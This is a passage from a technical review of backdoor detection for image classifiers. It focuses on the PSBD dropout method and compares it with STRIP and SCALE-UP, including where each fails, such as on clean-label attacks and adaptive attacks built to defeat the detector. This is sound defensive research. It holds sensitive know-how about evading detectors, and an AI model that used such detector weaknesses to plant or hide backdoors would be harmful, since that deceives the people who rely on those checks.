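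A short calculation shows why this can work. Let r be the poisoning rate, $\sigma_c$ the shift ratio of clean images and $\sigma_b$ that of poisoned ones. The training set is a mixture, so its shift ratio is $(1-r)\sigma_c + r\sigma_b$. If clean training images shift as often as validation images do, the difference between the validation set and the training set is

$$\sigma_c - \left[(1-r)\sigma_c + r\sigma_b\right] = r\,(\sigma_c-\sigma_b).$$

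The defender doesn't know r, but r is the same at every dropout rate, so the dropout rate with the largest difference also best separates clean from poisoned images.

With 10% of the data poisoned, $\sigma_c$ = 0.8 and $\sigma_b$ = 0, the training set's shift ratio is 0.72 and the difference is 0.08. With 1% poisoned, the difference shrinks to 0.008, which is about the sampling error of a shift ratio measured on 2,500 images. The calculation also assumes that clean training images shift as often as new ones. If the network has memorised the training images, they may shift less often than validation images, producing a difference unrelated to poisoning.

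Li and colleagues do not give a formula for weighing the two conditions when they favor different dropout rates. On CIFAR-10, their procedure led to p = 0.7 for the main backdoored networks and p = 0.8 for networks that an informed attacker had trained to defeat PSBD. Three passes can be enough at these rates because the network's confidence on most clean images falls so far that even a rough average shows the drop.

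The last step is to set the threshold. The validation set is 5% of the size of the training set, so on CIFAR-10 the defender computes 2,500 PSU values and uses their 25th percentile as the threshold. PSBD flags every training image with a lower PSU. If the threshold were 0.40 in the invented example, PSBD would correctly flag the triggered frog and pass the clean frog, but it would also flag the clean ship, a false positive.

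### Neuron bias

When dropout changes the predicted labels of images, the new labels tend to fall in one class. In a network that Li and colleagues trained on clean CIFAR-10 data, about 60% of the clean training images that changed label moved to class 3, cats. In networks with a BadNets or WaNet backdoor, almost all such images moved to class 0, airplanes, which was the target class. The other attacks produced the same shift, although it was weaker under ISSBA, which adds a different invisible noise pattern to each image.

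Li and colleagues explain the drift with a hypothesis they call neuron bias. Training biases some units towards the features of certain classes, and a trigger that always accompanies the same label makes this bias especially strong for the target class. With dropout off, a clean image has enough features to outweigh the bias. Heavy dropout removes many of these features, and the network falls back on the class it is biased towards. The prediction for a clean image of a frog then changes to airplane, while a triggered frog image keeps the airplane prediction it already had.

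In the earlier toy model, a triggered image kept its label because enough of the units carrying the trigger survived. Under neuron bias, the label could stay the same even if dropout erased the trigger completely. A defender could check this, because clean photographs of airplanes should then also keep their label, and PSBD should flag many of them by mistake. Airplanes make up about a tenth of the clean images in CIFAR-10, and the three lowest false positive rates on that dataset were between 10% and 12%. The match may be a coincidence, because Li and colleagues did not break the false positives down by class.

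The PSBD paper's direct evidence comes from feature maps, the grids of numbers that a convolutional layer computes from an image. The paper compares the last layer's maps for one clean image and its triggered copy in the BadNets network. The two sets of maps had little in common without dropout but became almost identical with it. A WaNet network gave a similar result. This fits the idea of a shared fallback better than that of a surviving trigger, which should have left a visible difference.

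The comparison is weak evidence, though. It covers one pair of images per network, and heavy dropout might make any two images produce similar features. The similarity also doesn't show that the shared features favour the target class. The criterion for a match was loose, since two values matched if both were non-zero and they differed by no more than 1. The colour scale in the appendix runs only from 0 to 1, and any two non-zero values in that range would match.

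Better support comes from an experiment without dropout. In *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, Wu and Wang (2021) took three ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 and made small changes to each unit's weights and biases, chosen to increase the error on clean images as much as possible. In the two backdoored networks, most misclassified images were assigned to the target class, class 0, even though none contained a trigger. In the network without a backdoor, the errors favoured another class, such as class 3. Wu and Wang suggest that units involved in the backdoor are dormant on clean images and that the changes activate them. Removing the most sensitive units cut the attack success rate below 4% for all six attacks they tested and lowered clean accuracy by 1.5 percentage points on average.

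Those results link particular units to the target class, as the hypothesis requires. However, Wu and Wang searched for the most damaging changes, whereas dropout removes units at random. Both teams also used class 0 as the target in these experiments. Changing the target class and checking whether the drift shifts to the new class would be a stronger test.

Tiny ImageNet fits the hypothesis less well. Clean images there drifted less consistently, and mostly towards a class other than the target, although some did move to the target. Li and colleagues suspect that these networks generalised too poorly to develop a strong bias. Triggered images still kept their predicted label at a suitable dropout rate. The network's bias towards a different class cannot explain this, so some of the trigger's signal probably survived. Drift towards the target class may help PSBD on CIFAR-10, but the method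 does not seem to need it.

### Results at high poisoning rates

Li and colleagues tested seven attacks on three datasets, with ten trials for each combination. Of the attacks not yet described, Blend mixes a faint cartoon picture into the whole image, and TrojanNN uses a computer-generated pattern. The poisoning rate was 10%, except for Adaptive-Blend, where it was 1% on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB and 2% on Tiny ImageNet. Each table cell gives the true positive rate and then the false positive rate.

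| Attack | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100% / 10.4% | 98.7% / 20.2% | 98.9% / 8.8% |
| Blend | 100% / 13.5% | 91.0% / 20.7% | 91.9% / 10.8% |
| TrojanNN | 98.3% / 17.1% | 95.2% / 21.2% | 96.1% / 22.2% |
| Label-Consistent | 99.2% / 13.0% | 94.4% / 20.3% | 83.9% / 3.9% |
| WaNet | 100% / 11.6% | 99.6% / 11.5% | 95.9% / 8.6% |
| ISSBA | 100% / 11.3% | 99.9% / 21.1% | 88.6% / 20.9% |
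| Adaptive-Blend | 98.2% / 18.4% | 89.9% / 19.4% | 94.9% / 9.5% |
| Average | 99.4% / 13.6% | 95.5% / 19.2% | 92.9% / 12.1% |

PSBD improves on the standard deviation most clearly for WaNet and Adaptive-Blend on CIFAR-10, where the older score had failed. It found all of the WaNet images and 98.2% of the Adaptive-Blend images.

The weakest results were for Label-Consistent and ISSBA on Tiny ImageNet and for Adaptive-Blend on GTSRB. Li and colleagues attribute the ISSBA result to a poor network, which classified only 45.5% of clean test images correctly, compared with 61.5% for a network trained on clean data. That can't be the whole explanation, because the TrojanNN network's accuracy was almost as low, at 47.0%, and PSBD still found 96.1% of its poisoned images.

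The 10% poisoning rate given for Label-Consistent cannot refer to the whole training set on Tiny ImageNet, and may refer to the target class. A clean-label attacker alters only images that already belong to the target class, and each Tiny ImageNet class holds 0.5% of the training images.

The average false positive rates are below 25%, even though the threshold is the 25th percentile of the validation scores. This is probably because the network is more confident about clean images it has trained on than about new ones. Clean training images would then have more confidence to lose, so fewer of them would fall below the threshold. A rate of 13.6% on CIFAR-10 would still remove about 6,100 of 45,000 clean images.

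Halving the poisoning rate to 5% changed the averages little. They were 97.3% / 15.2% on CIFAR-10, 93.7% / 18.9% on GTSRB and 93.9% / 12.6% on Tiny ImageNet, including the unchanged Adaptive-Blend results. The true positive rate fell more for some individual attacks. For Blend, it fell from 100% to 89.9% on CIFAR-10 and from 91.0% to 85.9% on GTSRB. For Label-Consistent, it fell from 94.4% to 84.4% on GTSRB. Li and colleagues suggest that fewer poisoned examples create a weaker bias, which random noise can disturb more easily.

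### Detectors that disturb the image instead

Like PSBD, STRIP and SCALE-UP assume that a triggered prediction survives disturbance, but they disturb the image rather than the network.

*STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) blends each input with random clean images, classifies the blends and flags the input if the predictions have low entropy. In the paper's example, the network labelled a clean handwritten 8 differently depending on which digit was blended in. With the trigger in the corner of the image, it labelled every blend 7, the target class. STRIP missed fewer than 1% of triggered images overall at a false positive rate of 1%, but the paper concentrated on triggers that work on any input.

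*SCALE-UP* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2023) multiplies all pixel values by several factors, such as 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11, and caps the results at the maximum brightness. The score is the share of these copies that keep the label predicted for the original image, and a high score is suspicious. The method needs only predicted labels, so it works on a model that the defender can query but not inspect. The threefold pixel multiplication in the earlier pilot study comes from this detector.

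Li and colleagues applied all three methods to the poisoned training sets and obtained these averages at the main poisoning rates:

| Dataset | PSBD | STRIP | SCALE-UP |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 99.4% / 13.6% | 68.9% / 10.7% | 89.9% / 24.4% |
| GTSRB | 95.5% / 19.2% | 61.4% / 9.9% | 45.4% / 33.8% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 92.9% / 12.1% | 53.8% / 9.5% | 72.2% / 25.1% |

STRIP's average combines very different results across attacks. On CIFAR-10, it detected at least 99% of the poisoned images for BadNets, Blend, TrojanNN and Label-Consistent, but only 5.0% for WaNet and 1.4% for Adaptive-Blend. Li and colleagues attribute the low rates to the cover samples that both attacks use. For WaNet, STRIP's blending of images may also obscure the slight warp that serves as the trigger. Guo and colleagues had earlier found the same weakness against WaNet on CIFAR-10, with an AUROC of 0.475, slightly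 worse than guessing.

SCALE-UP did better on WaNet on CIFAR-10, detecting 86.9% of the poisoned images at a false positive rate of 25.1%. The high false positive rate does not seem specific to this test, since *RPP* (2026) reports that SCALE-UP detected 84.2% of WaNet images at a false positive rate of 19.9% when the classes were balanced. But on GTSRB it detected only 12.9% of WaNet images while flagging 30.6% of clean ones, so brightening disturbed the triggered images more than the clean ones.

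The comparison favours PSBD in that it was built for training data, whereas Gao and colleagues and Guo and colleagues designed their detectors for inputs to a deployed model. PSBD also did not do best in every test. For BadNets on GTSRB, STRIP found 99.9% of the poisoned images at a false positive rate of 9.6%, less than half of PSBD's 20.2%. On CIFAR-10, SCAn, a detector that looks for classes whose internal features form two distinct groups, had an average false positive rate of only 1.3%. It found 83.2% of the poisoned images on average, but none of those from Adaptive-Blend.

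### A less favourable test

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SCR*, tested PSBD as a rival to their own detector, mostly at poisoning rates of 1% or 5% and on a wider range of attacks. PSBD's averages were much lower: 74.1% / 19.9% on CIFAR-10, 54.8% / 2.5% on CIFAR-100 and 53.0% / 4.1% on Tiny ImageNet. These are some of the individual results:

| Dataset | Attack | Poisoning rate | TPR | FPR |
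|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | BadNets | 1% | 100% | 11.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | WaNet | 5% | 99.0% | 22.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adaptive-Blend | 1% | 90.4% | 21.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | Label-Consistent | 1% | 95.8% | 21.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | SIG | 1% | 2.6% | 19.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | BAAT | 1% | 0.2% | 26.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | COMBAT | 5% | 14.1% | 25.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | Blend | 1% | 26.4% | 1.2% |
| Tiny ImageNet | BadNets | 1% | 93.8% | 11.5% |
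| Tiny ImageNet | WaNet | 1% | 4.3% | 2.0% |
| Tiny ImageNet | Adaptive-Blend | 0.3% | 3.0% | 3.6% |

On CIFAR-10, PSBD failed only on three clean-label attacks. SIG adds a wave pattern to images of the target class, BAAT uses a meaningful attribute of the image as the trigger, and COMBAT trains a generator to produce triggers. Across the eight dirty-label attacks, PSBD found 97% of the poisoned images on average.

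The three failures were worse than chance. A detector that flagged images at random would have equal true and false positive rates, but under BAAT, PSBD flagged 26.4% of the clean images and only 0.2% of the poisoned ones. The poisoned images therefore usually lost more confidence than the clean ones, which is the reverse of the pattern PSBD relies on, and no other threshold could have made low PSU a useful sign of poisoning.

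These reversals are also hard to reconcile with neuron bias, because the poisoned images were already in the target class and a drift towards it should have preserved their labels and confidence. PSBD detected Label-Consistent well, although it is also a clean-label attack. That attack uses adversarial perturbations to suppress the image's ordinary features, which forces the network to rely on the trigger. SIG leaves more of these features usable, so the network may rely less on the trigger when it classifies the poisoned training images. Yang and colleagues did not test this explanation.

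On CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, by contrast, the false positive rates are far below 25%, so the threshold taken from the validation images was very strict for the training images. For Blend on CIFAR-100, PSBD flagged poisoned images about 22 times as often as clean ones, and a looser threshold would probably have caught more of the poisoned images. A looser threshold would probably help less with WaNet and Adaptive-Blend on Tiny ImageNet, because PSBD flagged poisoned and clean images at similar rates.

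Yang and colleagues gave 30 clean images per class to the detectors that need them. That is 300 images on CIFAR-10, far fewer than the 2,500 that Li and colleagues used, but 6,000 on Tiny ImageNet, more than the original 5,000. A shortage of clean images therefore does not explain the failures on Tiny ImageNet. The lower poisoning rate is a more likely cause, since Li and colleagues found 94.4% of WaNet images on that dataset at a rate of 5%, while Yang and colleagues found 4.3% at 1%. But a low rate does not always cause failure, since PSBD found 93.8% of BadNets images on the same dataset at 1%.

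### Little theory, and no test on vision transformers

Li and colleagues acknowledge that PSBD, like most comparable detectors, rests mainly on experiments. Neuron bias is a hypothesis about why the method works, but it does not predict which class clean images will drift to or how many poisoned examples the network must train on before the gap appears. Guo and colleagues support SCALE-UP with a theorem, but it is narrow. They treat the network as a kernel regression, a much simpler model that predicts from similarity to the training examples, and their result concerns the limit in which poisoned examples become as numerous as clean ones.

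The second limit Li and colleagues name is the choice of networks and datasets. They ran the full benchmark only on ResNet-18. They also measured shift ratios on VGG-16 and again found dropout rates at which clean images shifted often and triggered images rarely did. They left vision transformers and larger datasets for future work.

Results for SCALE-UP suggest that PSBD may not carry over to vision transformers. *DetectViT* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested SCALE-UP on backdoored models built on vision transformers. SCALE-UP found 85% to 92% of triggered images in three image-classification tests, but its false positive rates were 31%, 42% and 65%. Transformers also have residual connections, so a defender could insert dropout in similar places, but the rate of 0.7 and the strong drift towards the target class come from small convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10.

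## How many passes are needed

Li and colleagues scored each image with three dropout passes, while Jin and colleagues prepared 100 noisy copies of each network. Both numbers can be reasonable, since some scores stabilize after a few passes and others need dozens. Beyond a certain point, more passes barely help because the remaining errors come from differences between the inputs.

### The sampling error of each score

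A score computed from k passes is an estimate that would change slightly if the defender repeated the passes with new random masks. Its standard error measures how much the score typically varies across such repeats.

The mean confidence is the easiest score to estimate. If the confidence varies from pass to pass with standard deviation s, the mean of k passes has a standard error of s/√k, so halving the error takes four times as many passes. PSU has the same standard error, because the confidence without dropout is fixed. In the invented example from the previous section, the clean ship had confidences of 0.65, 0.55 and 0.60, which gives s = 0.05 and a standard error of 0.029. Its PSU of 0.36 was only 1.4 standard errors below the threshold of 0.40, so three new passes might well have put it above the threshold. Three passes can therefore be too few for a borderline case like this one, but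 enough for a clear case like the clean frog, which had a PSU of 0.95 and a standard error of 0.012.

Estimating the standard deviation takes more passes. Pim and Pryer give the exact sampling variance of V, the variance estimated from k passes:

$$\mathrm{Var}[V] = \frac{1}{k}\left(\mu_4 - \frac{k-3}{k-1}\,\mu_2^2\right).$$

Here $\mu_2$ is the true variance over passes, and $\mu_4$ is the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean. For a normal distribution $\mu_4 = 3\mu_2^2$, so the expression reduces to $2\mu_2^2/(k-1)$ and the relative error of the variance is $\sqrt{2/(k-1)}$. Taking the square root roughly halves a relative error, so that of the standard deviation is about $1/\sqrt{2(k-1)}$.

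The number of label changes in k passes has a binomial distribution. If each pass changes the label with probability q, the label-change rate has a standard error of $\sqrt{q(1-q)/k}$.

| Passes (k) | Mean confidence | Standard deviation (relative error) | Label-change rate, q = 0.5 | Label-change rate, q = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.58 s | 50% | 0.29 | 0.13 |
| 10 | 0.32 s | 24% | 0.16 | 0.07 |
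| 30 | 0.18 s | 13% | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| 100 | 0.10 s | 7% | 0.05 | 0.02 |

The column for the standard deviation understates the error, because softmax confidences are often far from normally distributed. Suppose that an image's confidence in its original label is close to 1 on 95% of passes and close to 0 on the rest. With 30 passes, the relative error is then about 50% instead of 13%. With ten passes, there is a 60% chance that none of them changes the label, and the estimated standard deviation is then almost zero, although the true value is 0.22.

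The binomial formula also misleads when no pass changes the label, because an observed rate of zero gives an error of zero. *Calibrated and uncertain?* (Grefsrud, Blaser and Buanes, 2025) discusses the same problem for class frequencies, where a single observation would imply complete certainty about the next one. One remedy is to start from a flat prior, which treats every rate between 0 and 1 as equally plausible. After z label changes in k passes, the estimate is m = (z + 1)/(k + 2), with a variance of m(1 − m)/(k + 3). With no label changes, this gives 0.20 ± 0.16 after three passes and 0.03 ± 0.03 after 30. The wide margin after three passes is realistic, because an image that changes label on 30% of passes still has about a one-in-three chance of showing no change in three.

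The estimate of mutual information has a bias as well as random error. With one pass it is always zero, because there is no second prediction to compare. With k passes it is too low on average by a fraction of roughly 1/k, which is a third at k = 3 and 3% at k = 30. The bias has little effect on the ranking of inputs if they all get the same number of passes. But if a defender sets a threshold with 30 passes and then uses three to save time, the scores will be lower on average than those used to set the threshold.

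Quantities that describe a whole dataset need far fewer passes per image. Li and colleagues estimated the validation set's shift ratio from three passes on each of 2,500 images. If every image had a label-change probability of 0.8, the standard error would be 0.005. If 80% of the images always changed label and the rest never did, it would be 0.008, and reducing it would require more images rather than more passes.

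### Stopping when the evidence suffices

A fixed number of passes is wasteful for inputs that are easy to classify. Jin and colleagues therefore used the sequential probability ratio test, which reconsiders the evidence as passes accumulate. In the stage that looks for triggers, the defender chooses a threshold for the label-change rate and a margin δ. The threshold plus δ is the label-change probability assumed for clean inputs, $p_0$, and the threshold minus δ is the one assumed for triggered inputs, $p_1$. After n passes with z label changes, the likelihood ratio is

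$$\Lambda = \left(\frac{p_1}{p_0}\right)^{z}\left(\frac{1-p_1}{1-p_0}\right)^{n-z}.$$

The sequential probability ratio test computes Λ, the probability of the observed changes if the input is triggered divided by their probability if it is clean. Let α be the acceptable chance of flagging a clean input and β the acceptable chance of missing a triggered one. In its standard form, the test declares the input clean once Λ falls to β/(1 − α) and triggered once Λ reaches (1 − β)/α. Between these bounds, the defender makes another pass. Jin and colleagues give only the lower bound, but a defender who wants to stop early for both clean and triggered inputs needs both.

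Suppose clean images change label with probability 0.8 and triggered images with probability 0.05, and both error rates are 1%. The bounds are 1/99 and 99. Each label change multiplies Λ by 0.05/0.8 = 1/16, and each pass without a change multiplies it by 0.95/0.2 = 4.75.

- If the first two passes both change the label, Λ is 1/256, and the image counts as clean.
- If the first three passes all leave the label alone, Λ is 107, and the image counts as triggered.
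- If one of the first two passes changes the label, Λ is 0.30, and the test goes on.

On average, the test takes about three passes for a clean image and three and a half for a triggered one. A clean image has a 0.8% chance (0.2³) of keeping its label in all of the first three passes, which accounts for most of the permitted 1%.

The test takes much longer when the two kinds of input behave more alike. If triggered images change label with probability 0.5 instead of 0.05, each pass changes Λ less. A label change multiplies it by 0.625, and a pass without one multiplies it by 2.5. Reaching either bound then takes about 20 to 24 passes on average, while a test with a fixed number of passes would need about 50 for the same error rates.

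These calculations assume that all clean images share one label-change probability and that all triggered images share another, but real images vary. A clean image close to the decision boundary changes label more readily than a typical one, and Jin and colleagues found that some triggered images also lie close to the boundary. An image with a probability between the two assumed values can greatly prolong the test. In the second example, an image that changes label on 66% of passes gives no net evidence either way. The test would run for about 50 passes on average and then classify the image almost at random, so a practical version needs an upper limit on the number of passes.

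Variation between images also means that the tests may not achieve their intended error rates. Suppose that a tenth of the clean images already belong to the class that the network falls back on under heavy dropout, and that these images change label on only 5% of passes. The first test would flag nearly all of them, so its false positive rate would be about 10%, ten times the rate it was designed for. Lowering α would mainly add passes, because the test controls only the risk of misjudging an image's label-change probability, and for these clean images that probability really is low.

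Jin and colleagues also made their noisy copies in advance and used the same ones for every image. An unlucky set of copies therefore distorts the results for many images, and testing more images does not average the distortion away. Drawing new dropout masks for each input avoids this.

### The ceiling on detection

A simple model shows how much more passes can help. Suppose the average scores of clean and triggered inputs differ by a gap. Within each group, the inputs' true scores have a standard deviation of t, and for any one input the result varies from pass to pass with a standard deviation of s. After the defender averages k passes, the separation between the groups, measured in standard deviations, is

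$$d = \frac{\text{gap}}{\sqrt{t^2 + s^2/k}}.$$

More passes shrink only the second term under the square root. If the scores are roughly normal, the AUROC is $\Phi(d/\sqrt{2})$, where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. The √2 appears because the AUROC depends on the difference between two inputs' scores, and both scores vary.

With a gap of 0.5, t = 0.2 and s = 0.3, the results are:

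| Passes (k) | 1 | 3 | 10 | 30 | 100 | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.837 | 0.909 | 0.945 | 0.956 | 0.960 | 0.961 |

The AUROC rises by 0.07 from one pass to three and by 0.015 from ten to 100, and it never exceeds 0.961 with any number of passes. The remaining errors come from clean inputs whose true scores are more suspicious than those of some triggered inputs.

A defender can use clean images alone to estimate when to stop adding passes. The variance of k-pass average scores across images is t² + s²/k, where s² is the variance between passes on the same image and t² is the variance between images that remains however many passes are averaged. Suppose three-pass averages have a variance of 0.07 across clean images and single passes on one image have a variance of 0.09. Then t² is 0.07 − 0.09/3 = 0.04. Pass noise falls to a tenth of the total variance at k = 9s²/t²,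 which is about 20 here. This calculation doesn't estimate the gap between clean and backdoored scores, which depends on the trigger, so it shows when further passes stop being useful but not how good the detector will be.

The ceiling probably explains why the AUROCs were weaker, at about 0.8, in Jin and colleagues' tests with weight noise. With 100 copies, the standard error of a label-change rate is at most 0.05, so sampling noise can't account for much of the overlap, and doubling the number of copies would have raised the AUROCs only slightly.

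More passes lower the AUROC when triggered inputs vary more than clean ones and the detector flags low variation, because the gap in the formula is then negative. With the same numbers as before, the AUROC would fall from 0.16 with one pass to 0.04 with very many. Extra passes would only have reinforced PSBD's wrong ranking on the clean-label attacks where it flagged clean images far more often than poisoned ones.

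### Pass counts in published studies

Several researchers have studied how many passes a dropout score needs, but only in networks without backdoors, and mostly to judge whether a network's ordinary predictions are trustworthy.

*Towards Trustworthy AI for Glioma Diagnosis* (Mosquera Rojas, van der Voort et al., 2026) studied a network that outlines brain tumours on MRI scans and predicts their grade and two genetic features. The study varied the number of passes from 10 to 100 in steps of ten, at dropout rates from 0.2 to 0.6. The average uncertainty levelled off at about 20 to 30 passes, depending on the task, and the rest of the study used 30.

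However, they looked for the point where the average over the test set stopped changing. Averaging over its 236 cases makes the random error about 15 times smaller than for a single case. The change at low k probably reflects the downward bias of the mutual information estimate, which shrinks from about 10% at k = 10 to 3% at k = 30. A detector has to score single inputs, and the random error in those scores can still be large after the average has settled.

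In *Uncertainty-Aware Online Extrinsic Calibration*, Cocheteux, Moreau and Davoine (2025) estimated the relative position of a vehicle's camera and its laser scanner. They used the spread over dropout passes to set the width of an interval around each estimate, and judged the intervals by a score that penalises excess width and failure to contain the true value. The score improved most between 5 and 25 passes and slowly after that, so they chose 25. This fits the formula for the relative error of an estimated standard deviation, which gives 35% at 5 passes, 14% at 25 and 7% at about 100.

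Blok, Elchaoui Elghor and colleagues (2021) needed to rank images, as a detector does. Their system, described in *Active learning with MaskAL reduces annotation effort for training Mask R-CNN*, selects the broccoli photographs about which a network is least certain, so that people can label those first. After a preliminary experiment on how consistent the certainty estimates were, they chose to compare 20 and 40 passes when tuning the system.

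More passes do not always give better predictions. Gardoș (2026), in *Conditional Uncertainty-Aware Political Deepfake Detection with Stochastic Convolutional Neural Networks*, tried 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 passes on two networks that separate real political photographs from generated ones. With more passes, calibration error (the average difference between a network's confidence and its accuracy) hardly changed for one network and rose for the other, a ResNet-18. The ResNet-18's error was 0.090 with a single dropout pass, 0.139 with the mean of 20, and 0.138 with dropout off. Averaging removed the noise, but the mean converged to a prediction no better calibrated than the ordinary one.

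| Study | Task | Passes or copies used | Measured backdoor detection? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Poisoned training images | 3 | Yes |
| Jin and colleagues | Triggered inputs | 100 copies with weight noise | Yes |
| Feinman and colleagues | Adversarial examples | 50 | No |
| Mosquera Rojas and colleagues | Uncertainty on brain scans | 30 | No |
| Cocheteux and colleagues | Uncertainty in sensor position | 25 | No |
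| Blok and colleagues | Choosing images to label | 20 and 40 | No |
| Gardoș | Uncertainty in deepfake detection | 20 | No |

The plateau at 20 to 30 passes therefore applies to scores that measure spread at moderate dropout rates, not to backdoor detection in general. PSBD can use three passes because it averages confidences at a high dropout rate. A standard deviation estimated from three passes would have an error of about half its value.

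### Cost per input and cheaper estimators

Searching a training set once takes little compute compared with training the model. Scoring the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 with three passes each takes 150,000 forward passes. Training for 100 epochs takes five million, and each also requires a backward pass to update the weights. Searching for a dropout rate adds about 157,500 forward passes for each rate the defender tries on the training and validation images.

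A deployed model needs the extra computation for every input. Jin and colleagues timed their test with weight noise, excluding the time needed to prepare the copies of the model. The test took 230 milliseconds per image on the MNIST network, compared with 1.5 for an ordinary prediction, and 431 to 437 milliseconds on the two face networks, compared with 7 to 8. They considered this acceptable for systems that handle few inputs or have plenty of computing power.

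The mutation test's extra running time did not always make it more accurate. In the same experiments, Jin and colleagues tested Feinman and colleagues' second measure, which is based on closeness in the last hidden layer and took 3 to 41 milliseconds. On three of the four networks, this measure's AUROC for triggered images was above 0.99, while the mutation test's was between 0.82 and 0.97. The mutation test did better only on the face network with a watermark trigger, where its AUROC was 0.81 and the other measure's was 0.71.

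A defender can avoid much of the repeated work if the randomness enters late in the network. Everything before the first dropout layer gives the same result on every pass, so it can be computed once and stored. In Jin and colleagues' tests, the noise affected only the fully connected layers, while VGG-16 does nearly all of its arithmetic in the convolutional layers before them. Storing the convolutional output could have removed most of the extra time on the face networks. PSBD would gain little from this, because its first dropout layer comes at the end of the first of eight residual blocks, and the other seven would still have to run on every pass.

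Cocheteux and colleagues suggest copying the input k times and processing the copies as one batch, each with its own dropout mask. On hardware with spare capacity, this takes less time than running the passes one by one, though the amount of arithmetic stays the same. A sequential test loses some of its advantage, because it can no longer stop after any single pass. Small batches are a compromise between running passes in parallel and being able to stop early.

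#### Calculating the variance without sampling

*Sampling-free Epistemic Uncertainty Estimation Using Approximated Variance Propagation* (Postels, Ferroni and colleagues, 2019) replaced the random passes with a calculation. It starts with the variance that dropout adds to each unit and carries this through the network one layer at a time. For a linear layer with weight matrix W, a covariance matrix Σ becomes exactly $W\Sigma W^{\top}$. For a nonlinear step such as the softmax, the method treats the function as linear near the current values, so Σ becomes roughly $J\Sigma J^{\top}$, where J is the matrix of slopes.

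The full covariance matrix is too large for image networks, since its size grows with the square of the number of units. For these networks, Postels and colleagues kept only each unit's variance and ignored correlations between units. The calculation then takes about as much computation as an ordinary forward pass.

On nine small regression datasets, the method took 0.06 seconds, while sampling with 10,000 dropout passes took 3.3 to 5.1 seconds. The method's predictions were usually about as good. If sampling time is proportional to the number of passes, 100 passes would have taken only 0.03 to 0.05 seconds, so the method might not save any time for a detector that uses 100 or fewer passes on networks of that size.

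The accuracy of the calculated variance depends on where the dropout layers are. In a small network with dropout just before the last hidden layer, it matched the value that sampling converged to. In a network that labels every pixel of a street scene, with dropout in its central blocks, it was far too low. It differed from the sampled variance by 93.7% on average, although the same regions of the image stood out as uncertain. A detector could still use variances on the wrong scale if they ranked inputs in the same order, because its threshold could be set on the calculated values. Postels and colleagues did not test this ranking on backdoors.

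PSBD would be particularly hard to approximate this way because it uses eight dropout layers in a row and switches off most units. The straight-line approximation also works best for small disturbances, and a label change is a large one. In the simplest version of the approximation, the mean output under dropout equals the output without it. PSU would then be zero for every image, so the calculation cannot replace the passes that PSBD uses.

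#### Multilevel sampling

Pim and Pryer adapted multilevel Monte Carlo, a technique from scientific simulation, to dropout. There, a coarse grid typically takes little computation but gives a biased answer, while a fine grid is accurate but takes much more. The technique runs the coarse simulation many times and adds a correction from a few paired runs of both. With dropout, the levels are estimates from different numbers of passes, such as 4, 8 and 16. Each correction reuses the passes of the level below, so the two estimates are strongly correlated and their difference varies little.

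They report efficiency gains over ordinary dropout sampling with the same number of passes, but their formulas do not support this for the mean. With levels of 4, 8 and 16 passes and a budget of 1,000, the best allocation gives the mean a sampling variance of $0.0058\,\mu_2$. Averaging all 1,000 passes gives $0.001\,\mu_2$, almost six times less. This is because a single dropout pass is an unbiased estimate of the mean and takes the same computation at every level, so there is no coarser version that takes less computation. For estimates of the variance, assuming normal outputs, ordinary sampling has a sampling variance almost eight times smaller.

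Their method also includes a formula that is more useful to a defender. It updates a variance estimate when new passes arrive, using only the means and variances of the old and new groups. A detector can therefore begin with three or four passes on every input and add more for borderline cases, without discarding or repeating the earlier ones.

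## Thresholds, false alarms and rare triggers

Extra passes make a score more precise, but a defender still needs a threshold to turn the score into a decision. PSBD's threshold is the 25th percentile of the clean validation scores. Li and colleagues describe that percentile as roughly the share of clean training data the defender can tolerate losing.

PSBD sets its threshold at the 25th percentile of the validation images' scores, so it can flag many images even when no one has poisoned the training data. If clean training images score like validation images, PSBD will flag about 12,500 of the 50,000 images in an unpoisoned CIFAR-10 training set. Li and colleagues do not report the actual number. On their poisoned versions of CIFAR-10, the false positive rate was between 10.4% and 18.4%. At those rates, PSBD would still flag 5,200 to 9,200 images in the unpoisoned set. PSBD therefore ranks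 images by how suspicious they are, but a long list of flagged images is not evidence of a backdoor.

Li and colleagues suggest that the drift of clean images under dropout might one day reveal the target class. Drift alone would not prove that a backdoor exists, since most label changes in their network trained on clean data also went to a single class.

### How many flags are right

Precision is the share of flagged images that really are poisoned. With a poisoning rate of r, it is

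$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\cdot\text{TPR}}{r\cdot\text{TPR} + (1-r)\cdot\text{FPR}}.$$

The table applies this formula to PSBD's results on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. The first and last rows use Li and colleagues' rates, and the middle row uses the rates from Yang and colleagues' test.

| Attack | Poisoning rate | TPR / FPR | Poisoned images flagged | Clean images flagged | Precision |
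|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 10% | 100% / 10.4% | 5,000 | 4,680 | 52% |
| BadNets | 1% | 100% / 11.3% | 500 | about 5,600 | 8% |
| Adaptive-Blend | 1% | 98.2% / 18.4% | 491 | about 9,100 | 5% |

PSBD found every BadNets image at poisoning rates of both 10% and 1%, and its false positive rate hardly changed. Precision fell from 52% to 8% because there were a tenth as many poisoned images at the lower rate. A flag multiplies the odds that an image is poisoned by TPR/FPR, which is 9.6 in the first row. At a poisoning rate of 10%, a flag raises the odds from 1:9 to about even. At 1%, it raises them from 1:99 to about 1:11.

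AUROC does not show this problem because it does not depend on the poisoning rate. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) therefore recommends reporting precision for rare attacks, but warns that precision is misleading if attacks are more common in the experiment than in the real world. Low poisoning rates can also weaken the signal itself. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) attributes its low detection rates for several detectors to its low poisoning rate, and notes that the papers introducing those detectors used much higher poisoning rates.

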